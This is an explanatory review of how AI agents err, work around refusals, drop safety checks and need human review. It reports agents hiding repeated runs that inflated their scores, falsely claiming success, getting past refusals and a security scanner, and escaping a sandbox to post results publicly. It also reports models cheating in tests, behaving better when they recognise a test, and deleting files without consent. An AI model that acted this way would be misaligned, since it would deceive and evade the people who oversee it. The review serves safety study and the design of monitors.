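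In general, confirming tests cannot refute the guess if every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, but they can if the guess is broader than the rule.

The snooker agent could have discovered its mistake by trying to confirm its guess. The guess was one particular match, and the question listed conditions that the match had to meet. The agent looked up the scores for each frame, which was a sound check because they could have ruled the match out, but it went wrong in how it used the results.

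The same distinction applies to the 95 failed runs, because Wason measured which evidence people looked for, whereas these agents already had the evidence and did not use it. The agents behaved most like a person explaining away an awkward fact in the 19 runs where they acknowledged the evidence and carried on.

In the other 41 cases, the agent may have missed the evidence among a large amount of text, which is how Song and colleagues explained many errors in routine work. The records therefore don't support calling all 60 cases confirmation bias. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the contrary evidence just before the agent's next decision. If the agent then changed its conclusion, it had probably overlooked the evidence earlier.

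### Open-ended research

Research is the hardest case, because nobody can give the agent a procedure for discovering what people do not yet know. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO was too new to be in the training data of the two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

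On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The coding procedure excludes sensible ideas that turn out not to work, so failing to invent something is not necessarily an error. However, both agents did err in their write-ups. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out.

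If the agents knew that the task ruled this out, the repeated runs were violations rather than knowledge-based mistakes. Owen and Bye treat the resulting gains as outside the task's scope, but they do not decide whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

Novelty explains only part of the shortfall. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, so it had to follow a method rather than invent one, and it still did not match the original result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not disclose, but it also fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments, although the method was known to work.

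In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents similarly tended to abandon ideas too early. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus computing time. It did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The graders scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

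One question was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the human paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A separate agent that reviewed the finished paper had made much the same objection.

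On the other question, the agent planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method produced some positive results. Both agents drew a firm conclusion from very little evidence, one against its ideas and the other in favour. These are knowledge-based mistakes to the extent that the agents had to judge the evidence for themselves. But they had also been told how long to explore, so stopping early may partly have been a lapse, like those that occur when agents lose track of instructions during long runs.

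The agents kept to the same approach through fifteen rounds of revision, although their internal reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This fits Rasmussen's observation that people seldom backtrack when reasoning about a new problem. The design of the test may have contributed, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer.

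These agents were more honest about their results than those in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to inflate results, and the agents dropped attractive claims that experiments contradicted. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. So agents can act on contrary evidence, at least when told to look for it. The tests' different goals may also explain the gap, because Epoch AI's agents had a numerical score they could raise by repeating runs.

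Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the test's designers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the rejections were not close, and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions with different software.

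Sol seems to do better when people have already worked out the method. Kirgis and colleagues note OpenAI's report that Sol helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Deciding what to try and when to give up was harder for the agents in these tests than running the experiments.

### Frequency, harm and visibility

Errors in new situations could be more common than other errors, more harmful, or only harder to see. The evidence for each claim is different.

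The 60.5 per cent error rate for decision spans suggests that errors on new problems are frequent, but not every decision involves a new problem, and the same mistake can be counted several times. The rate also isn't comparable with Shan and colleagues' rate for faulty tool calls, because a call is a much smaller unit than a span. No study has counted the opportunities for error at each level of cognitive control.

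Task difficulty creates a further problem, because new tasks also tend to be hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and give every attempt at the first task a 10 per cent risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90 per cent risk. Those risks would match the observed failure rates, but they would not distinguish the attempts that failed from the attempts at the same task that succeeded.

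AUROC, a standard measure of such predictors, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. The 10 failures and 10 successes make 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets 1 wrong, so its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance, because every attempt at the same task has the same predicted risk.

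In real data, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a predictor based only on difficulty could score 0.945 overall. Tools that monitored the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when the task and model stayed the same.

The gap between 97.3 and 36.9 per cent in the deep-research runs may have the same explanation. A hard question could produce both unsupported claims and a wrong answer without one causing the other. Six combinations of model and software attempted every question, so researchers could compare failed and successful runs on the same question. The comparison would still mix different models.

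Epoch AI's experiment with the SDPO paper is a better test of novelty because it kept the model and task the same and changed only whether the model had the method. But it covered only one task, and Fable 5 fell short even with the paper. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that agents err more often in new situations.

The evidence that these errors do more harm is weaker. In 92 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs, no action affected a shared or outside system, and the rejected research papers mainly wasted money and computing time. In simulations, by contrast, agents that lost track of a prohibition deleted emails and suspended accounts. A wrong diagnosis could be just as damaging if the agent acted on it in a live system, but these studies did not let agents do that.

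The deep-research runs also show that the most common errors may not be the most harmful. Gaps in evidence were the most common type, but runs with them were less likely to fail than runs with several rarer types, such as skipping a check or clinging to an early candidate.

The best-supported claim is that these errors are harder to see. Wang, Feng and colleagues gave language models the records of 1,000 runs and asked them to find the error spans. With a simple prompt, the models identified the first error in 10 to 16 per cent of runs, and the best result with a specialised method was 24 per cent. In the essay run, where the final answer was correct, many of the models given a simple prompt found no error.

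Shan and colleagues' checker, by contrast, caught most of the faulty tool calls in failed runs. The tests were too different to compare directly, but there is a clear reason to expect a gap. A program can look up whether a file exists, but no lookup can settle whether six failed ideas are enough to show that a problem has no solution.

An expert can often spot such a mistake fairly easily. Nguyen confidently identified the false conclusion about the detector, but he and his colleagues had already spent months on the question.

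## Do an agent's own workarounds raise the risk?

A workaround is another route an agent takes to its goal after the first one fails or is blocked. Agents would be far less useful without workarounds, because servers time out, files move and services reject valid requests. Someone who hands over a day's work does not want the agent to give up after ten minutes because a website was slow. The agent that repaired its faulty rented machines during a research task was doing what its users wanted.

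A workaround becomes risky when someone put the obstacle there on purpose, or when the new route lacks a protection the old one had. An agent can also make an earlier error worse by continuing without fixing it or telling anyone.

### Correcting and admitting errors

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested what agents do after another agent has made an error. They collected errors that agents had made in three sets of simulated tasks, covering customer service, scripted requests and personal apps. They restored the situation just after each error and let other agents continue. In one case, an agent had switched on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software had reported success, so nothing warned the next agent of the mistake.

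Twelve models produced 5,760 runs from 129 such situations. In each run, the model received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a full repair plan. To recover completely, the agent had to undo the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In customer service, it also had to follow company policy and tell the user about the error.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16 per cent of recoveries without help and 27 per cent with a plan. The averages across all models were 2 and 5 per cent. Telling agents that an error existed, or even where it was, made little difference. In customer service, agents corrected the error in 9 of 455 runs without help, 11 when told it existed, 14 when told where it was and 54 when given a plan.

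Those rates include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which Dokme and colleagues knew of no fix. On errors they had shown could be fixed, the best model with a plan completed 54 per cent of recoveries in customer service and scripted requests. Six of the twelve models still completed fewer than 10 per cent.

Most models also rarely told the customer about the error. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74 per cent of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6 per cent. Most of these agents had inherited another model's error, and they might behave differently after making their own. Telling the customer matters because a finished task can hide the damage. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs.

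### Faults and refusals

A fault occurs when a tool fails during a task the agent is allowed to do, whereas a refusal occurs when whoever controls the system does not permit the result. Finding another route to the same result is usually welcome after a fault, but it defeats the purpose of a refusal. For example, a company that stops an agent from moving customer data into a supplier's folder does not want the agent to copy the data there either.

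Some refusals do allow an agent to continue once it meets a condition. *LEANGUARD*, a system that checks an agent's actions against rules, may block an action until the agent has looked up the user or obtained confirmation. An agent that takes the required step is complying with the rules rather than working around them. When *LEANGUARD* (2026) told agents what was missing, they recovered properly from 9.1 per cent of denied actions, up from 5.5 per cent.

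A fault does not always justify a workaround. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, covers cases where a necessary tool keeps failing and no alternative exists. The agent should report the failure, and it fails the test if it patches together a result and presents it as complete.

An agent persists in the same way after a refusal as after a tool error because the two can look much alike to the model. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of three programs that run agents. All three return a refusal to the model as ordinary text, in the same form as a tool error and with no separate marker, so the model can tell them apart only by their wording.

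Common measures of recovery do not help an agent learn the difference between recovering within the rules and evading them. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) scores recovery as the success rate divided by a term that grows with the amount of text the agent processes. An agent that evades a rule and finishes after processing little text therefore scores as well as one that does the same within the rules. Lian and colleagues describe another benchmark that counts switching tools as the correct response even when the original tool returned an access error.

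Their own experiment measured how well agents separate the two cases. In each of 43 scenarios, one tool call failed and another tool could achieve the same result. The researchers presented the failure as a fault in some runs and as a refusal in others, keeping the request and the tools the same. They defined discrimination as

D = share of runs that switch after a fault − share that switch after a refusal

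An agent that switches in 80 per cent of runs after a fault and 10 per cent after a refusal scores 70 percentage points. An agent that always switches or never switches scores zero, because the reason for the failure doesn't affect what it does.

Without further prompting, the agents mostly told faults from refusals. But tool developers often add a recovery hint to an error message, suggesting another way to continue, because such hints help after a fault. When Lian and colleagues placed a hint next to a refusal, seven of the nine models got round the refusal in 46–100 per cent of runs, up from 3–30 per cent without the hint. In the 24 high-risk scenarios, which included exporting all customer records, agents got round 62 per cent of refusals that came with a hint.

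In one case, a user asked an agent to put a customer list in a folder whose contents an outside supplier collected every night, which company policy forbade. When a hint appeared next to the refusal, gpt-4o-mini got the list into the folder in 9 of 10 runs, but it never did so without the hint. In each of those nine runs, it told the user that the supplier could pick up the list.

### Mistake or violation?

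An agent that works around a refusal commits a violation if it recognised the limit and makes a mistake if it did not. The refusals in Lian and colleagues' main study gave company policy as the reason, so every agent was shown the limit. But an agent might have read the hint as permission from the same system that had just refused. It would then have misapplied the usually good rule of following a tool's advice.

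The effect of a one-sentence hint gives some support to that reading, because the alternative tool was available without the hint and an agent set on evading the policy could have used it anyway. But the hint may only have drawn the agent's attention to a workaround that it then used knowingly. The rates alone don't show how many of these runs were violations.

Research on cheating has produced clearer examples of both violations and misunderstandings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks with set limits, and counts it as cheating when a model goes outside those limits to reach its goal. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, some models considered in their visible reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it, which makes the action a violation. Others later described the forbidden action as allowed, and AISI accepts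 that this may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Often the model had written nothing about the action beforehand, so someone classifying the failure could not tell which it was.

A false premise can make the question even harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions did not knowingly attack anyone. A model that carried on after meeting good evidence that the systems were real made a knowledge-based mistake if it misread the evidence, or committed a violation if it understood it.

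Agents often stop when they meet a limit. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on tasks behind a gate that enforced several boundaries. In both versions of the test with the gate, all 15 runs that met a blocked path ended with the agent reporting the refusal. Agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 cases overall, all with the same combination of software and model, and the gate stopped every attempt. The wording of a refusal may matter too, since *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that how a search tool phrased its refusal affected whether an agent gave up.

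The software around the agent can also make the difference between a refusal and a fault clearer. In tests on four models, Lian and colleagues removed hints from refusals but left them in fault messages, and the rate at which agents got round high-risk refusals fell from 63 to 18 per cent. When the software also recorded which results it had refused and blocked other routes to them, the rate fell to zero in the tested scenarios. Agents still recovered from 82 per cent of faults, compared with 83 per cent without any defence, so preventing harmful workarounds barely reduced useful ones in these tests.

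### Recovery that drops a safety check

A workaround can do harm without defying any refusal. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied tasks in which the agent had to take a precaution first, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. Seven models attempted twelve tasks under three conditions: no faults, random faults, and a temporary failure of the service that provided the precaution. The researchers judged whether protection was in place by checking the actual files, uploads and queries, not the agents' reports.

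| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection lost at any point | Protection lost after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | n/a |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Faults in the protective service therefore raised the overall rate by about 16 percentage points, which is good evidence that recovery can make an agent less safe. But workarounds added to a problem that was already large. Agents skipped the precaution in a third of runs when nothing had gone wrong, and even under the worst condition only 41 of about 123 losses came after a fault.

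The models failed in different ways. Qwen Plus lost protection 58 percentage points more often when the protective service broke, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36 runs under that condition. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a precaution after a fault, but in 25 of 36 runs it had ignored the precaution from the start. Someone who looked only at workarounds would have rated it among the safest. Several of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the newest agents.

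In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent lost protection after a fault, it still completed the task. The user would have received the uploaded report or the database result with no sign that protection had been lost.

Ma and colleagues classified these runs by their effects, so the level of each failure is unknown. An agent that dropped a scan may have forgotten it, as agents do when a summary omits a prohibition. It may also have failed to apply a rule it still had, or decided to go without the scan. The strongest candidates for violations are 68 runs in a follow-up experiment, in which agents kept planning unprotected operations after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was not in place.

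A gate that checked the precaution immediately before each sensitive action prevented every loss of protection in 576 scheduled runs, whereas agents without it lost protection 97 times. But blocking alone often left the work undone. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with the gate alone and 21 of 33 when the gate also gave guidance on an acceptable alternative. Lian and colleagues found that advice given with a refusal led agents astray, but this gate covered every route to the sensitive action, so agents could follow the advice without bypassing the precaution.

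Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, provide weaker evidence. They compared a simple tool-using program with versions that repaired failed calls. The repairing versions broke more policy rules when a tool's interface had changed unexpectedly, which Sigdel and Baral attribute to over-correction. But they give no figure for that increase, and across all 1,000 test tasks the violation scores were almost identical, at 0.168 without repair and 0.166 with it. The programs were also fixed scripts, not language models, so we can infer little from them about how a persistent agent would treat a rule.

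### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed account of persistence outside an experiment. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

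In one incident, the model found a significant improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model decided to post on GitHub, although it was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox, got out and posted the result.

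OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries cited it. The damage was modest, but OpenAI had not intended the disclosure and could not undo it.

In the other incident, the model was trying to solve a problem when it noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way past it. The model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was doing this to circumvent the scanner.

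OpenAI did not classify these actions by level. The codes below are an interpretation based on its description.

| Step | Most natural code | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing GitHub over Slack | Rule-based mistake: the model followed the contest's usual procedure despite a specific exception | A lapse if it had taken up the Slack instruction and lost track of it; a violation if it recognised that the instruction ruled GitHub out |
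| Getting out of the sandbox | Knowledge-based, but undetermined between mistake and violation | Reasoning that showed whether it took the block for a fault or a limit |
| Seeking the private solutions | Undetermined | Task rules that covered other systems' work, and signs that the model recognised them |
| Getting past the scanner | Knowledge-based violation | Evidence that the stated reason did not guide the action |

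The choice of GitHub could easily have been a lapse, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The escape from the sandbox is harder to explain innocently. An agent could take a blocked connection for a network fault, but one that spends an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox has probably understood that the sandbox is meant to contain it. OpenAI's description of this incident does not include the model's reasoning, so the procedure for coding trajectories leaves the question open.

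These incidents also expose a weakness in approving actions one at a time. Each step may look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. Lian and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale in a log that contained a refusal followed by a call that no rule prohibited.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

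OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

That result is encouraging but hard to weigh. OpenAI gave no counts, and it chose the situations and graded the misses itself. The model might not have attempted the same action in every replay. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The lack of harm makes it a free lesson on Reason's scale, but doesn't show that the action was minor. No serious incidents have been found since then, but that depends partly on how well the monitor can detect them.

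OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that limited release with close monitoring works. The basic facts are more credible than its evaluation of them, because they embarrass the company and the GitHub submission was public.

### Human workarounds and drift

People work around obstacles for reasons similar to an agent's. British Rail's shunters, for example, could not do their job within the rules. An agent is in much the same position when its instructions require a result that its permissions don't allow. A developer who responds only by adding another prohibition may repeat the railway's mistake.

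Rasmussen later described how a whole organisation can move towards an accident in this way. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures push everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation, and people may not know exactly where that boundary lies. Each shortcut that ends well makes the next one seem normal, until practice has drifted so far that unusual conditions can cause an accident.

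An agent that starts every run without memory of earlier ones cannot drift like this, because it does not remember that a shortcut worked. Ma and colleagues found ambiguous evidence of drift within a single run. When they set the protective service to fail once, twice or three times, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7, 16 and 20 of 36 runs, respectively. However, an agent that tries again will succeed if the service fails once but not if it fails three times, so the increase may not mean that the agent became more willing to drop the protection. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

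Training is a more plausible route, because an undetected shortcut that finishes the task earns the same reward as honest work. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

The people who run agents can drift too. Among 403 distinct refusal messages that Lian and colleagues collected from public policy files, at least 62 pointed the agent towards another way to continue. Most of the people who wrote them were presumably trying to be helpful. A successful workaround also hides the fault that made it necessary, so the person who could repair a broken scanner may never hear about it. The experiments described here each lasted a single run, so they could not detect a change in practice over months.

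### How much models differ

Tests of cheating suggest that agents can be capable without persisting in harmful ways. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal adds the rates for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1 per cent), Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent).

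Small differences between these rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but its confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the best and worst models, however, is far too wide to be due to chance alone.

AISI likewise found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter more. Every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

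But cheating differs from a workaround. Gray Swan's cheating category covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. An agent can do any of these without meeting an obstacle first. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A workaround after a fault may be proper. The two overlap when an agent meets a limit and crosses it to finish the task, so a cheating rate is at best a rough guide to how an agent will respond to refusals.

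Agents can also overstep on harmless tasks where nothing blocks them. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four coding agents asked to tidy up a project deleted an old configuration file without the user's consent. Preventing workarounds would not have stopped these deletions.

Safety tests may understate how often some models cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in one environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1 (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it). This was a quick experiment on a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If the effect is general, a model that recognises a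 safety test will cheat less than it otherwise would.

The harm from a given rate depends on what the agent can reach. A configuration error made one AISI test impossible to solve, and the model taking it was so persistent that it tried to get into the institute's own systems from the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

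### When to continue and when to ask

An agent that meets an unexplained block can try another route or stop and ask someone. Let *q* be the probability that continuing would be wrong, either because the block is a refusal or because the new route omits a necessary protection. Let *H* be the harm if it is wrong, including the cost of any repair, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the person asked would give the right answer, continuing is better when

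q × H < c

Suppose the shop's refund agent tries to send a customer $200 and the payment service returns an unexplained error, but a second payment tool is working. There is a 3 per cent chance that the shop has frozen the refund because it suspects fraud, in which case the $200 would be lost if the agent sent it with the second tool. The expected loss from using that tool is 0.03 × $200 = $6. If asking a colleague costs $2 in time and delay, the agent should ask. It should use the second tool without asking only if the chance of a freeze is below 1 per cent ($2 ÷ $200).

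*q* is the hardest quantity to estimate. It is close to 1 when a message cites company policy and close to 0 for a plain timeout. For messages in between, the agent depends on the wording, and Lian and colleagues' results suggest that a helpful hint can lead it to treat a refusal as if *q* were low. Clearly labelled refusals would therefore reduce both wrongful workarounds and unnecessary questions.

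*H* is largest when nobody can undo the action. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step to find when an error became impossible to repair. In all nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, that moment was the erroneous action itself, so asking afterwards would have been too late. Where repair is easy, an agent can often act first and report afterwards.

Asking first can add little work for the agent. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries in customer service took a median of 15 model calls when it had a repair plan that told it to ask first, and 11 when it did not. The plan itself may account for some of that difference. In practice, waiting for a person to reply will often take longer than four extra calls.

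The inequality applies only to doubtful cases. Once an agent has recognised a refusal, it should not decide for itself whether the harm outweighs the inconvenience, because the person who set the limit may know of dangers that the agent cannot see. Rules can be wrong, as the emergency procedure on Piper Alpha was, and the divers who ignored it had no time to consult anyone. An agent with a blocked upload can usually report the refusal and wait.

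## Which steps should people check?

The three levels suggest that software should check routine steps and whether the agent follows known rules, while people check what it does in new situations. Cummings (2014) made a similar proposal in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, before language-model agents existed. She argued that skill-based behaviour is the best candidate for automation if the sensors are good enough, but that people should stay involved in both rule-based and knowledge-based reasoning.

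Leaving rules to software as well is riskier. A program can enforce the shop's thirty-day refund limit, but it will also refuse a late refund for a recalled product unless someone has written that exception into it.

Other proposals don't depend on the levels. People could check actions that would do the most harm or can't be undone, check at set points in the run, or check when the agent has recently made errors or seems unsure. One way to compare the proposals is to estimate how much loss each one prevents per minute of a reviewer's time.

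### The value of a minute of review

For the steps at one level,

loss avoided per minute = [N × e × (1 − s) × d × L] / (N × t)

N is the number of steps, and e is the share that contain an error. The agent corrects a share s of those errors itself, and the reviewer has a chance d of catching each one that remains. L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches, and t is the minutes needed to review one step.

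The number of steps, N, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. It affects how much there is to review, but not the value of each minute of review. Routine work can therefore produce most of the errors, as it does in people, and reviewing it can still be a poor use of time.

The numbers below are invented for one day's work by the shop's refund agents.

| | Routine | Known rule | New situation |
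|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (N) | 2,000 | 300 | 40 |
| Error rate (e) | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Share the agent catches (s) | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance the reviewer catches the rest (d) | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Loss per uncaught error (L) | $20 | $50 | $150 |
| Minutes to review a step (t) | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| **Loss avoided per minute** | **$0.13** | **$0.98** | **$1.20** |

With these numbers, the reviewer should start with the new situations. But if the chance of catching an error there is 30 per cent instead of 40, the value of checking them falls to $0.90 a minute, and it becomes better to check rule-following. The switch happens at about 33 per cent, so a small drop in how well people judge unfamiliar problems can change what they should check first.

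Which steps people should check also depends on what the automatic checks catch. Suppose software catches 70 per cent of the rule-based errors that the agent misses. Human review of rule-following is then worth only $0.29 a minute, so even the weaker reviewer is again more useful checking new situations. A company that sends its reviewers to new situations before it has built the automatic checks may be wasting their time.

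A larger problem, which the averages don't show, is that losses within one level can easily differ a thousandfold, because a level does not indicate severity. The routine steps in the table lose $20 per error on average, but checking a routine $200 refund with the same error rate would be worth $1.28 a minute, more than checking a typical new situation.

The formula leaves out the harm done when a reviewer rejects correct work. It also treats errors as separate, although an early error can spoil every step that follows.

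### Stakes and reversibility

People have to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it, because a request made afterwards is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research. Since people cannot approve every action during a long run, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

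This rule is easier to apply than one based on levels, because developers can classify most actions in advance. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system that lets users supervise agents, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it could open a menu or place an order. A language model judges whether each click needs approval.

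*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) provides some evidence that such gates work. It studied agents that had done a job correctly and were then falsely accused of a mistake, which led some of them to undo good work. One gate blocked every destructive action until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it reduced this over-correction by about 72 per cent. Another gate applied only when the recent transcript showed warning signs, such as a false confession, and it reduced over-correction by about 74 per cent. In these tests, a gate based only on the type of action did nearly as well as one that also depended on the agent's behaviour.

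Even so, checking every irreversible step can require many approvals. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated the back office of an online shop and counted refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and the final report that the job was done as irreversible. Each run had 17 such steps on average. The shop would need a further rule, such as a minimum amount of money, to decide which of them a person should check.

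The greater weakness of checking only irreversible actions is that such an action may be the last result of an earlier mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's beliefs as always reversible, because software can restore them by cutting back the text the agent works from, whereas the agent's changes to the outside world may be permanent. A check limited to permanent changes therefore misses a wrong belief.

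Suppose the refund agent wrongly concludes that a customer's account is closed and, forty steps later, asks permission to post a cheque instead. The name and amount are correct, so the request looks fine. The reviewer would have to ask how the agent concluded that the account was closed to catch the error.

### Early errors, late signs

*Failure as a Process*, the study of 1,794 coding runs, examined how long such a mistake stays hidden. The runs came from seven models, each in three agent programs, working on 89 tasks in a command-line environment. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign that something was wrong. They defined the point of no return as the step after which the agent was never seen to recover correctly.

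| Event in failed runs | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no return | 12 |
| First visible sign (in runs that had one) | 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

There was often less time to intervene than the table suggests. The table's medians for the decisive error and the point of no return are five steps apart, but the median gap within a run was one step. In 39 per cent of failed runs there was no gap, while in 239 runs (20 per cent) the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error. The first visible sign typically came about ten steps after the decisive error, when many runs could no longer be recovered.

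In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent was committed to the wrong location, where it then wrote every page. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the project's history.

A person who checks only at the end would find such a failure after the agent had done all the work. The final report may also be misleading. In 26 per cent of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and 84 per cent of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the work as it happens.

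A final check can still be useful. The point of no return describes what the agent did, but a person might have rescued the website in a minute by moving the pages into the right folder. When a task is short and easy to repeat and test, checking only the result may be the best use of a reviewer's time. The models also date from 2025, so newer agents may make their decisive errors later or notice them sooner.

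Annotators who know that a run failed may also mark the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels by restarting a coding agent many times from different points in its failed runs. If a labelled step caused the failure, the agent's chance of success should be lower just after it than just before. Four language models labelled the first mistake in 47 failed runs, but for 107 of their 162 labels, the chance of success did not fall. The same was true of 5 of the 10 labels the researchers tested from a human annotator.

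That result suggests that nobody should design a checkpoint for exactly step 7. It does not overturn the medians in *Failure as a Process*, where two people reviewed every failed run to find the decisive error rather than the first mistake.

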